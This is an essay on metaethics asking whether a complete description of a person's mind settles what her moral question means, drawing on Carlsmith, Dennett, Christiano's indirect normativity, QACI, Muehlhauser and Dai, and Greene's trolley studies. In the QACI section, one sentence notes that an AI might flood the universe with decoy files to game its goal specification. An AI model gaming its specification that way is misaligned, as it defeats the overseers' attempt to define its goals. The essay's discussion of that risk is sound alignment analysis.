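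The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was attracted to the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for them, has examined this difficulty. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular slot. Its designers could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot, because their values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and moods. Idealisation is meant to turn this mixture into a clear set of values, so nobody can check the procedure against values that were already there.

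Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If reading it would make Ana an egoist, should her idealised self read it? She might call the change brainwashing beforehand, but she would call it insight afterwards. Giving her full information seems to require having her read the novel, but we still wouldn't know which description is true.

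The same thing can happen with her promise. Suppose the researchers find that Ana accepts three claims:

- It is right to break her promise in order to help the stranger in front of her.
- It would be wrong to break the promise in order to help a stranger in another city who needed her just as much.
- Distance makes no difference to what is right.

These can't all be true. The researchers try two procedures. Each gives Ana every relevant fact and unlimited time, and requires her to remove the contradiction.

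| | Vivid reflection | Detached reflection |
|---|---|---|
| How Ana thinks | She imagines as fully as she can what each person is going through | She reads about each person in a plain report, when nothing has stirred her feelings |
| What changes | The distant stranger comes to seem as urgent as the near one | The near stranger comes to seem no more urgent than the distant one |
| What she gives up | That it would be wrong to break the promise for the distant stranger | That it is right to break the promise for the near stranger |
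| Her verdict | Stop and help | Keep the promise |
| What she thinks of the other procedure | It hides what suffering is like | It lets strong feelings crowd out obligations |

The researchers can predict both verdicts exactly, but this doesn't tell them which one answers Ana's question. Both procedures leave her with a consistent view. A defender of vivid reflection could say that the detached Ana doesn't know what it is like to be the stranger. A defender of detached reflection could reply that she does know, and has stopped this knowledge from influencing her too much. Firth wanted his observer to be both vividly imaginative and dispassionate, but for Ana these requirements lead to different verdicts.

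Ana's own attitudes may not decide which procedure to use, because she may trust herself most when she is calm and also admire people who are moved by suffering. Even if she clearly preferred one procedure, Carlsmith sees a drawback in letting that preference settle the matter, because she could then never be mistaken about how to reflect. Asking which procedure she would prefer if she were idealised doesn't settle it either, since the vivid Ana would choose vivid reflection and the detached Ana would choose detached reflection. Carlsmith compares this approach to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote under the best voting system.

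Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. The researchers could have ten copies of Ana think for a thousand years and approve each step of her reasoning. Carlsmith finds that he can always ask why not use a hundred copies, or add another set to supervise the first.

The proposal has its best chance if reasonable procedures converge. If the vivid Ana and the detached Ana would come to agree after longer reflection, their starting points would matter less. Whether they would agree is partly an empirical question, and the researchers could test it on as many procedures as they liked. They might well find agreement on some matters. For example, no plausible idealisation would lead Ana to conclude that robbing the stranger is right. Carlsmith adds that some indeterminacy is tolerable, since some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald.

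Convergence is less likely to settle hard cases, where people most want help. Yudkowsky allowed that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. He was content with this as long as humanity ended up somewhere nice to live. That may be reasonable for someone building a machine, but none of the procedures supplies the standard by which an outcome counts as "nice".

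So for Ana's promise, the description fixes what she would conclude under each idealisation, but it may not fix which idealisation, if any, determines what her question means. The researchers could add a premise, such as that people judge best when they are calm, but this would be a normative assumption, like those they needed to sort her rested answers from her tired ones. Running a copy of Ana to interpret the question would not avoid the choice, because they would still have to decide how the copy should reflect.

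Carlsmith leaves this choice to Ana rather than to an outsider. He thinks that her possible selves are advisers, and that it is up to her how far to trust them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. Similarly, Ana could learn that both kinds of reflection would end with her keeping the promise, and still wonder whether to stop keeping it. As on Gibbard's view, she would then be making a decision that no prediction about her could settle.

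## What a human interpreter could add

The researchers could ask a human interpreter, Ines, what Ana means by "right" instead of trying to work it out themselves. But they could also make a complete description of Ines's mind. If a complete description of a human mind contains too little information to settle what a moral question means, it is hard to see where Ines would get the missing information.

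Whatever Ines contributes is either in the complete description of her mind or not. If it is, at least one complete description of a human mind contains what was missing, and the researchers could run Ines's program instead of asking her. A defender of the argument may reply that her description contains it only in a form that somebody has to interpret. But then Ines needs an interpreter too, and so does that interpreter. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) lists three philosophical problems with getting machines to learn human values. One is that it is unclear how a system's physical or computational structure determines the content of its values. Ines's brain has a physical structure, so this problem applies to her too.

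If her contribution is not in her description, it isn't information about how her mind works. It might be a fact about the town where Ana grew up, but a longer description would include that too.

If Ines grew up in the same town as Ana, she may understand what Ana means long before anyone has made sense of Ana's neurons. But that would only show that she can detect the meaning, as a thermometer detects a room's warmth. To show that interpretation needs somebody like Ines, we would have to find something she adds rather than detects.

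### Knowing which person one is

A description can leave out which of the people in it is oneself. Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper whose bag was leaking, until he realised that the bag was his own. Sider, in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, points out that something in Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. Yet he had believed all along that the shopper with the leaking bag was making a mess. A fuller description of this shopper would not have stopped him either, unless he also believed that he was the person it described.

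Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, adapts a case from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, in which a soldier performs heroic deeds and then loses his memory. The soldier could read everything ever written about the hero without realising that he was reading about himself. In 1979 Lewis extended the idea to two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

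This looks like a good model for what Ines adds. Ana's description contains an enormous number of states, and Ines could identify one of them as Ana's question.

But the researchers could point to the question in Ana's brain and still not know whether it concerned well-being or the rules of her town. Lewis's gods know everything that anybody in their world means, if there are such facts, so the knowledge they lack can't be the knowledge the researchers lack. Location matters only if the outside-facts thesis is true. The researchers would then have to know which of two Anas with identical brains they were studying, but a label with her address would be enough.

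Some philosophers doubt that words like "I" and "here" raise any special problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote that "the entire topic is an illusion", although *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes Perry's answer to them as devastating. In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, Ball argues that if thinking is computation with inner representations, no thoughts are indexical, meaning that none depends on who has it the way the word "I" depends on who says it. If Ball is correct, Ines has no special kind of thought to contribute, and even if he is wrong, her special thoughts concern where things are, not what "right" means.

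A rule for reading Ana's description would be more useful than a pointer to a place in it. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an agent's code for one part that turns a history of events into a number and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the program can confirm that the agent chooses this way, it reports the first part as what the agent wants. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero for everything. The program can be far simpler than the wants it finds. It would probably fail on Ana, because her brain is unlikely to keep her wants in one separate part. But it shows that what somebody has to add from outside may be quite small, and that a machine could apply it.

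### Using a word instead of describing it

Ines also has a concept of rightness, which she can use without analysing it. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky observes that an exact written description of how the brain encodes blue would not look blue. He thinks a full written account of what makes moral judgments true would likewise leave Moore's question feeling open to readers, even though they would not be missing any fact, because the account would not be in the form their brains use.

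Ines can therefore say, "Ana is asking whether it's right to stop," and understand her own sentence, much as someone can translate the French "bleu" as "blue" without a theory of colour.

People also use "right" when they make decisions, and deciding is different from predicting. The philosopher Richard Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about his psychology and wonders how likely it is to last, he is no longer relying on it and has to make up his mind again. In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that even someone with a perfectly predictable brain can't be given a prediction that she would be wrong to reject. Reading the prediction would change Ana's brain, so the researchers would have to allow for the effect of her believing it. The prediction would then be accurate only if she believed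 it, so she would not be mistaken if she rejected it.

Moran and MacKay give good reasons to think that Ana can't replace deciding with reading about herself. They don't show that she needs Ines, because Ana has to make the decision herself. When Ines imagines herself in Ana's place, she uses her own concept of rightness, which may differ from Ana's. Russian has separate ordinary words for light blue and dark blue, so a Russian translator who meets the English word "blue" has to find out which shade the speaker means. Similarly, "Is it right to stop?" can mean "Am I allowed to stop?" or "Do I have to?" If Ines's language had a separate word for each, she would have to find out which Ana meant, and she would look in Ana's description.

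### Dennett's intentional stance

Perhaps there is nothing to find until somebody interprets Ana. The usual source for this idea is Dennett, who held a more careful version of it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. The intentional stance is the only practical way to predict what a good chess computer will do. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour in this way reliably and in enough detail.

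Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares, and they foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss a pattern that he thought was real, which is that countless other movements would also have placed the order.

Critics have objected that the theory is circular. Ines's stance towards Ana is itself a state of mind, so if Ana has beliefs only because Ines takes that stance, Ines can take it only if somebody takes a stance towards Ines. Dennett can answer that nobody has to take the stance, as long as it would work if somebody did. Similarly, an island whose shape people can see only from the air had that shape before there were aircraft. This is a good answer, but it implies that Ines only observes what Ana means and does not help to determine it.

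In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person. Each would dismiss whatever didn't fit as noise, and there might be no deeper fact about which was right. Ines might treat Ana's tired answers as noise, while a colleague dismissed her rested ones. If both made good predictions, Dennett would not insist that one had found what Ana really meant. This would be a case of the open-content thesis. Ines could choose a reading, but her choice would not make Ana's question any more definite.

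### Committing oneself to a reading

A choice can sometimes settle what words mean. Suppose two companies sign a contract for delivery "in spring", then disagree about when spring ends, and an arbitrator rules that it ends on 31 May. Neither company had a date in mind, but 31 May is now the correct date for the purposes of the contract. The arbitrator has added a date that no description of the signatories' minds would have contained.

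Gibbard gave a more general reason to think that interpreters add commitments. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he extended his expressivism from moral judgments to judgments about meaning. On this view, to say that Ana means addition by "plus" is to say something about which sentences she ought to accept, and claims about what she ought to accept express plans. So when Ines says what Ana means, she is partly planning how to use words in Ana's position. That would explain why the researchers can't find Ines's contribution in a list of facts.

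However, a plan also has content, so somebody who doubts that a description of Ana fixes what she is asking can also doubt that a description of Ines fixes what she is planning. The arbitrator avoids this difficulty because other people already understand her ruling, but she also has authority that Ines lacks, since the companies agreed to accept her decision. If Ines ruled that "right" meant "permitted by the town council", Ana could reply that this was not what she was asking, and we would take Ana's word over the ruling.

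### Asking the simulated Ana

If Ana's own account matters so much, the researchers can run her program and ask her for it. Suppose they ask what she wanted to know when she wondered whether it was right to break her promise, and she replies, "Whether he needed me more than my friend did, or whether I was just looking for an excuse."

The simulation's answer is only another output, which some would take as a reason why the researchers need a human interpreter. But the real Ana's reply would also be a series of sounds that somebody had to understand, so any doubt about the simulation's answer applies to hers too, unless the two differ in a relevant way. Searle argued in 1980 that they do. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If Searle is right, the simulation understands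 nothing. But if the program is accurate, it still gives the answer Ana would have given, so researchers who speak English learn as much from it as they would from her.

A more serious problem is that Ana may be wrong about what she means, like the chemist who thought "fire" meant the release of phlogiston. The simulation helps a little, because the researchers can reset it to the moment she asked her question and word their own question a hundred different ways, without one answer influencing the next. If the answer is "his need" when they mention the stranger first and "my friend's trust" when they mention the promise first, they should not treat either as a definition.

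### Christiano's formalisation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a proposal of this kind precisely enough for mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would find the right standard, instead of specifying the standard itself. Christiano wanted to give a powerful machine a goal without having to write down what is good. His proposal has three steps:

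1. Record what a person sees and does under controlled conditions, and use the simplest model that fits the record to define what they would do in other conditions.
2. Imagine this person in a favourable environment, with enormous computing power and as much time as they need.
3. Let whatever they eventually decide define the machine's goal.

The machine can reason about how the process would probably turn out without anyone having to run it, as a chess player can see that a position is winning without working through every line.

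Ana's researchers can skip the first step because they already have her description. This avoids a problem that Christiano himself pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). If the universe follows simple laws, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially a description of the whole universe, from which we learn nothing about the person in particular.

Christiano offered his formalisation as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI, and it is not a theory of what "right" means. It is still a useful test, because writing a formal proposal requires spelling out what people usually leave to common sense.

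Leake and Persson spell this out in much more detail in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. In their scheme, a real person receives a computer file, thinks about it for a set time, and sends a file back. The mathematics defines what the person would have sent back if the first file had been different. This requires finding both files inside a description of the universe. The scheme considers pairs of programs, one that extracts a file from the state of the world and one that replaces it with a different file of the same length, and gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast.

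Even finding the files can go wrong. An earlier post, *QACI*, warns that changing the supposed file might only produce garbage, and that somebody, possibly the AI itself, might fill the universe with decoys that are easier to find than the real files.

If the researchers used a method like this on Ana, they would have at least four choices to make:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
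| What to ask her | "What did you mean by 'right'?" | "Is it right to stop?" |
| When to stop | After one day | When she says she has finished |
| Which output to use | The file she sends | What she says aloud while writing it |
| How to read it | As English | As a formula |

Leake and Persson read the answer as a formula. Their scheme evaluates the text "1+2" as 3 and rejects "hello" because it isn't mathematics. Their example of an opening message is "return a good scoring of actions". The mathematics doesn't define "good", so the person who receives the message has to understand the word. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano also relies on human understanding when he defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. In both proposals, people outside the description decide how to ask the question and read the answer, but they leave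 the meaning of "good" to the person described.

This counts against the claim that an outsider has to supply the meaning. Some of the outsiders' choices also don't affect that meaning. If the researchers tell Ana to type 1 for yes and 0 for no, they decide what 1 means without adding anything to what she means by "right".

The choice of when to stop matters more. After a day, Ana might say that she was wondering what she owed her friend. After a thousand years of philosophy, she might have a theory of obligation and sincerely believe that she had been asking about it all along. The researchers would have to decide which account was more faithful to her original question, which is as hard as choosing between vivid and detached reflection.

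Christiano's method leaves many of these decisions to the simulated person, who can keep thinking until satisfied, but somebody still has to write the first message and define what counts as finishing. In the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, he suggests using a description of a person only to convey a general instruction, such as to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes. He thinks such instructions are much less fragile than a direct definition of anyone's values. That is plausible if many different first messages would lead Ana to the same answer. Otherwise, the researchers need a normative assumption to choose between the answers. Having a human choose would not help, because that person's reasons would be in yet another description.

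### Whether the interpreter has to be human

To understand Ana's reply, an interpreter needs to know her language and have a concept close enough to hers. Some humans, such as very young children, don't meet these conditions.

The interpreter doesn't have to share Ana's commitments. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who goes to a dinner with a vegetarian friend and says, "You shouldn't eat that. It has meat in it." The speaker may be happy to eat meat but can still apply the friend's standard correctly.

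McDowell argued that moral standards may be harder to apply from outside. The acts that people call cruel or unfair may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without seeing why cruelty and unfairness matter to those people. An outsider who didn't see this would not know how to apply the words to a new case. Ana's program removes part of this difficulty, because the researchers can run it on the new case and see what she would say. But the program also reproduces her mistakes, and the researchers may need some grasp of what matters to her to recognise those mistakes.

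In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky says that Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips, is no more computing what is right than a pocket calculator is. Clippy might still be able to interpret Ana. It could run her program, learn what she treats as a reason, and work out that she would withdraw her tired answer if somebody pointed out that the stranger was bleeding. It could do this without wanting to help him, just as Raz's meat-eater can understand a vegetarian's reasons without wanting to avoid meat. Some philosophers would reply that nobody fully understands "right" without being at least slightly moved by it. If so, Clippy could not interpret Ana's question, and neither could a human who knew exactly what other people called right but had never cared about it.

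## Using facts about cognition to find out what someone is asking

A description of Ana's mind might help her ask her question more clearly, even if it can't settle by itself what she is asking. Muehlhauser thought many people who ask moral questions need this kind of help. He proposed first asking them what they mean and, if they couldn't say, turning to empathic metaethics, the study of the thinking behind their question.

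### Replacing the word

*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* treats moral disputes like the argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it, which ends once both sides have to replace the word "sound" with what they mean by it. In the moral version, which Muehlhauser called austere metaethics, the philosopher answers a question only after the speaker has replaced the moral word. In one of Muehlhauser's invented dialogues, the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the Northern European welfare state is better, and explains that by "better" he means tending to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Evidence can then answer the question, and Muehlhauser thinks it favours the welfare state. In another, the theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and by "ought" he means that a just and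 loving God approves. Muehlhauser thinks there are no gods, so he replies that this definition doesn't connect to reality.

Many people can't supply a replacement. Muehlhauser tried the exercise on people and found that most who weren't theists realised they didn't know what they meant by "morally good". Those who do offer a definition may soon give it up. He imagined a man called Roger who defines "morally good" as producing the greatest pleasure for the greatest number. A philosopher asks Roger whether it would be good to wire everyone to a pleasure machine for life and send them into deep space. Roger decides that he must have meant satisfying people's wants. The philosopher then describes a simulation that makes everyone believe their wants have been satisfied, and Roger withdraws that definition too.

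Muehlhauser thought this could go on for centuries, and he suspected that no definition anyone gives for "ought" matches what they mean by it. But Roger hasn't wasted his time, because he has rejected two definitions he would otherwise have relied on.

### Several senses of "meaning"

In the discussion under *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, Muehlhauser distinguished several things that people might call the meaning of a sentence such as "It is right to stop":

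- what the speaker intended to assert, according to the truth conditions they would endorse if asked
- what the sentence asserts according to its grammar and the first definition of each word in the *Oxford English Dictionary*
- what the speaker intended to assert, according to the truth conditions that a full analysis of their cognitive algorithms would reveal, which the speaker can't observe
- for "ought" sentences, something Muehlhauser attributed to Sawin: the way a part of the mind devoted to "ought" relates normative concepts to one another, without referring to anything physical

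Muehlhauser doubted that the mind has such a part. Austere metaethics uses the truth conditions that speakers endorse, while empathic metaethics aims at the ones their cognitive algorithms determine. He saw no need to call either one the real meaning, as long as people make clear which they are talking about.

Dai doubted that a word means whatever a speaker announces it means. Suppose a lecturer, Bob, says, "By 'sound' I mean acoustic waves," and then adds, "Sorry, I misspoke, I mean auditory experiences." If his first announcement had fixed the word's meaning, he would have had nothing to correct. Or suppose Bob doesn't notice the slip, and a newcomer, Carol, writes it down. Alice, who has heard the lecture before, tells Carol how Bob uses the word, and Carol changes her notes. She would have no reason to change them if Bob's announcement had fixed the meaning.

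Muehlhauser replied that announced meanings are common in law, science and textbooks. He was right, but a legislature can make "vehicle" include roller skates by passing a law that says so. Bob is reporting how he already uses a word, and he can get this wrong. The same is true of Ana when the researchers ask her what she means by "right".

### Disagreements that disappear

Dai also described cases in which the austere method goes wrong even though everybody follows it correctly. In one, two board members of an institute discuss what kind of AI to build. One is a deontologist, who thinks morality consists of duties, and the other is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. Each wants an AI that reasons the way they do and says, "We should build mine."

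Suppose they replace the word "should". The deontologist says that by "We should do X" he means that X is obligatory given certain axioms. The consequentialist says she means that X maximises expected utility according to a certain utility function. Each can check the other's reasoning and find no error, so by the austere method they have no disagreement, even though they still have to decide what to build.

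Dai's other case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who is nearly always right. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only the closed box, and otherwise nothing. The player may take only the closed box or both boxes. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what would probably be true if the player made it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can cause. The million is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

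Two decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. When asked to replace the word "rational", the one who favors taking both says he meant what causal decision theory recommends, and the one who favors taking one says she meant what evidential decision theory recommends. Their restated claims are compatible, but they still disagree about which choice to make.

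Muehlhauser answered that the two theorists agree about what the two theories recommend, and really disagree about which action has the highest expected value. Dai pointed out that an action has an expected value only relative to a decision theory, and each theorist can already do both calculations. Muehlhauser then suggested that they disagree about which action is most likely to fulfil the player's desires. Nesov asked why desires, or likelihood, should be what matters, and complained that Muehlhauser was making the question more precise but less accurate. Muehlhauser invited the other two to say what the disagreement was about without using "should" or "rational". Nesov thought they had to address the question as it was asked. That leaves it without a definition, but this seems better than adopting a definition that makes the disagreement disappear.

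Muehlhauser's better answer for the board members was that a completed cognitive neuroscience might show that they mean the same thing by "should", even though they announced different definitions. They would then be contradicting each other in the sense that empathic metaethics studies. But this also means that the austere method can't be trusted to show whether two people disagree. One of Muehlhauser's readers on LessWrong also doubted the method, because people often change their minds about whether an act is moral after a useful discussion, without changing their definition of "moral" and often without having a clear one.

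As a modest repair, Dai proposed that when the deontologist offers his definition, the metaethicist should ask whether he thinks he disagrees with the consequentialist. If he does, he should conclude that his definition doesn't capture what he means, and treat it as a guess about the nature of what he ought to do. Muehlhauser thought that we can't wait for perfect definitions, because people have to write laws and do science now. He considered the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" more useful than anyone's intuitions. But astronomers didn't give up any question they were trying to answer when they adopted that definition. If the board adopted a definition of "should", its members would still wonder which AI to build.

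### Sound and fire

Muehlhauser and Dai used different comparisons. In the argument about the tree, people use the word "sound" for two different subjects, and comparing moral disputes to that argument makes them look like misunderstandings. In the argument about phlogiston, chemists had rival theories of one subject, fire, and this comparison makes moral disputes look like unfinished research.

Dai's evidence for the second comparison was that people accept both senses of "sound" but won't accept one another's moral definitions. If an egoist says that murdering Bob is right, meaning that it serves the egoist's own interests, a believer in divine commands doesn't answer, "Well, that's true." Another commenter noticed a practical difference. When only a deaf person is present, a loudspeaker can make a sound in one sense and not in the other without causing a problem, but a law can't both allow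 and forbid the same marriage.

Muehlhauser explained people's resistance differently. In the post that preceded *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, he observed that people use moral words to persuade, so a moralist will insist that something is "just wrong" whatever definition anyone is using. He also doubted that human beings share a concept of morality. Persuasion plausibly explains the resistance in some arguments, especially angry ones, but it works less well for the board members, who could be calm and still unable to carry out both plans.

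In a moral dispute, it normally seems that at most one side can be right. As Elliott and Isserow note, this is easy to explain if both people mean the same thing and one asserts what the other denies. But Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can genuinely disagree while meaning different things. They may be negotiating, often without realising it, over how to use a word. The board members could each use "should" in their own sense and be arguing about which sense ought to guide the institute. That would be a real disagreement, but unlike the ones about sound and fire.

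People can also mean the same thing by a word and still have a dispute that is only about the word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, uses William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, although they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Chalmers then supposes that everyone in the argument intends "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community. They now mean the same thing, and some of them are mistaken about what that is, but the dispute is still about a word. So even if neuroscience showed that the board members meant the same thing by "should", their dispute could still be only about language.

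Chalmers's test is to forbid the disputed word and see whether people can still disagree about something relevant to the original dispute. The board members' dispute passes easily, since one can say "Let's build this one" and the other "Let's not". Dai suggested a similar test, that a disagreement is substantive if it makes a difference to what to do in at least one possible situation. That seems too broad, because it counts some disagreements about words as substantive. Two judges may agree on every fact about roller skates and disagree only about whether the word "vehicle" covers them. If the law bans vehicles from playgrounds, their disagreement still affects whether a child wearing skates has to leave.

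### Tracing Ana's question

Empathic metaethics is for people like Muehlhauser's Alex, who wants to do what is right but isn't sure what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist tells her that she has failed to ask a coherent question. The empathic metaethicist offers her a "stack trace" of her question. In programming, a stack trace lists the procedures that were running when a program failed and shows which had called which.

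Muehlhauser admitted that he didn't know the details. He thought the effort was worthwhile for moral words, but not for "sound", because moral words are about what we want, and we often don't know what we want. This is a weak reason in Ana's case, since she could know exactly what she wants and still wonder whether it is right. A better reason is that her question may depend on things she hasn't noticed. Unlike Muehlhauser, the researchers have a complete description of her mind in which to trace them.

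The researchers might find that Ana's question rests on a false assumption. Suppose the trace shows that her question starts from a memory of having promised her friend she would come, but the message she sent reads "I'll come if I can." Strictly speaking, she made no promise, so her question as she put it has no answer. She may feel relieved, or she may think that her friend was counting on her anyway and that "I'll come if I can" obliges her to come unless something serious prevents it. Even after the researchers show her the message, she has to judge how far it binds her.

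The trace might also show that she is asking two questions with one word. Suppose one process compares what the stranger and her friend stand to lose, and finishes when she decides to stop. Another evaluates whether her friend could fairly complain, and continues after the decision, while she composes an apology. Then she has been using "right" to ask both what to do and whether she would be wronging her friend. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since perhaps she should stop even if she would owe her friend an apology for it.

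Finding two processes would not be enough to show that someone is asking two questions. A parent may check a child for fever with a hand and then a thermometer, and is asking only one question. In Ana's case, the evidence for two questions is that she uses the results differently, one to decide and the other to apologise. But Ana has to say whether the two questions cover everything she wanted to know. If she still wants to know whether stopping is right, all things considered, then separating them has not dissolved her question as it dissolved the one about the tree.

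To look for influences that Ana has overlooked, the researchers can reset her program, change one detail of the scene and run it again. Suppose they get these results, and afterwards tell her about each one:

| Change to the scene | Ana's verdict | What she says about it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Stop | |
| A nurse is already on the way to the stranger | Keep the promise | "Of course. He doesn't need me then." |
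| The stranger is shabbily dressed | Keep the promise | "That's awful. It shouldn't matter." |
| Everyone in town thinks promises come first | Stop | "Then they're all wrong." |

Ana had mentioned neither nurses nor clothes when she explained her question, and she hadn't noticed that both change her verdict. She accepts the nurse as a reason but is ashamed that the clothes influence her. Learning about the nurse's influence helps her put her question better. She was asking whether to break her promise for somebody who needs her in particular, rather than for anybody in trouble. The influence of the clothes gives her grounds to distrust some of her answers. Psychologists look for influences like these in experiments on moral judgment.

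The researchers could have predicted both of her comments, since the program outputs those too. But to conclude that need is part of her question and clothing is a distraction, they have to assume that what she endorses after learning of an influence has more authority than the influence itself. This assumption seems reasonable, but it can fail. If shabby clothes made her wonder whether the stranger was a con artist who had robbed a neighbour, she might disown the thought out of embarrassment even though it deserved some weight.

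The last row of the table narrows what "right" could mean for her. If she were asking what her community permits, the town's unanimity should have settled the question, but she still said the town was wrong. She may be asking about well-being, or about rules that everyone could accept, and the researchers can look for a scene in which these give different answers. Her verdict would be evidence about what she means, but it would also be a moral judgment, and she could be mistaken.

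Researchers could easily misread evidence of this kind, as the comparison with fire shows. A record of the chemist's thoughts would show phlogiston in most of his reasoning about fire, though phlogiston was only his theory of fire, not what he meant by the word. Similarly, if Ana thinks about well-being whenever she asks what is right, well-being may be what she means by "right" or only what she believes makes acts right. Her reaction to the town is more informative, because it shows what she is prepared to deny while still using the word "right".

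One commenter in the same discussion thought that scientists don't need to worry about what people intend. Gregor Mendel wrote about "factors" of heredity, and later biologists identified these with stretches of DNA because this made good sense of his laws, without having to find out what he had in mind. The researchers could likewise look for whatever property makes the best sense of how Ana uses "right". But they would have to decide which of Ana's verdicts the property must fit, whereas biologists could check Mendel's laws by breeding peas.

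### Whether to follow the brain

A reader of lukeprog found the empathic metaethicist more worrying than the austere one. The austere one might be callous, but the reader called the empathic one "a meddler" for offering to help people decide what it was right for them to feel. The reader preferred just to clear away confusion and bias. Another reader replied that clearing these away can't always be neutral, because if every view but one is misguided, steering people away from misguided views leads them to the one that remains.

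Ana has less to fear from the researchers if they give her the results in the table and let her decide what to make of them. They would be meddling if they announced that her question was really about need and answered that instead. Dai doubted that anyone had to look inside the brain, because people such as John von Neumann had made clear progress in understanding rationality with little or no neuroscience. Muehlhauser agreed that neuroscience was less central to metaethics than his recent writing might suggest.

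Nesov raised a more basic difficulty when Muehlhauser mentioned scientists' progress on what it is for a brain to value something. Nesov answered that this was no better than working out what a particular decision theory recommends. He wrote that "what the brain recommends is not automatically relevant" to what should be done. Muehlhauser agreed, if "should" has its intended meaning. Just as someone can know what causal decision theory recommends and still wonder how many boxes to take, Ana could read a complete trace of her own thinking and still wonder whether to stop.

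Nesov treats intuitions and definitions as tools for referring to something that neither captures exactly. As people come to understand a subject, they may find an explicit definition that works better than their original intuition, and they can train new intuitions to match it. If they do this too early, they may lose track of what the original intuition was about. The same could happen to Ana if she gave up every consideration that she couldn't immediately defend. It would be safer for her to use the trace the way an astronomer uses a report of a scratch on the telescope's lens, which helps identify the marks in a photograph to disregard but not the stars that are there. Once she knows that clothes affect her verdicts, she can discount the verdicts they affected, but whether to stop still depends on the stranger and her friend.

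## What experiments on moral judgment show and what follows

The researchers discovered the effect of the stranger's clothes by running Ana's mind again with one detail changed. Psychologists can't reset a person, but they can do a similar test by giving different people slightly different versions of a story. Many of their experiments use a puzzle that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the stranger, although both acts sacrifice one life to save five.

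### Scanning people while they decide

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional response that the thought of flipping a switch does not. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene 2001) reports two experiments that he and four colleagues ran to test this. In each, nine people lay in a brain scanner and judged whether the action proposed in each of 60 dilemmas was "appropriate". Some dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The experimenters classed a moral dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and the injury did not come merely from redirecting an existing threat. Examples were pushing the stranger and stealing one person's organs to save five others. They classed other moral dilemmas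 as impersonal, including turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

During the personal dilemmas, the scans showed more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. Greene also expected people who approved of a personal harm to answer more slowly, because they would be overcoming an emotional response. The average response times seemed to confirm this, at 6.8 seconds for "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds for "inappropriate".

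The philosopher Selim Berker explained in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) why these averages were misleading. The personal dilemmas included one about an architect who could push an unpleasant boss off a building, to which nearly everyone immediately says no. Suppose 20 people consider an easy dilemma and a hard one. All take three seconds over the easy one, and 19 say no. All take seven seconds over the hard one, and ten say no. If we pool the answers, "yes" takes 6.6 seconds on average and "no" takes 4.4, even though people said yes to each dilemma as fast as they said no. When Greene's team later left out the easy cases, the difference in the real data was no longer reliable.

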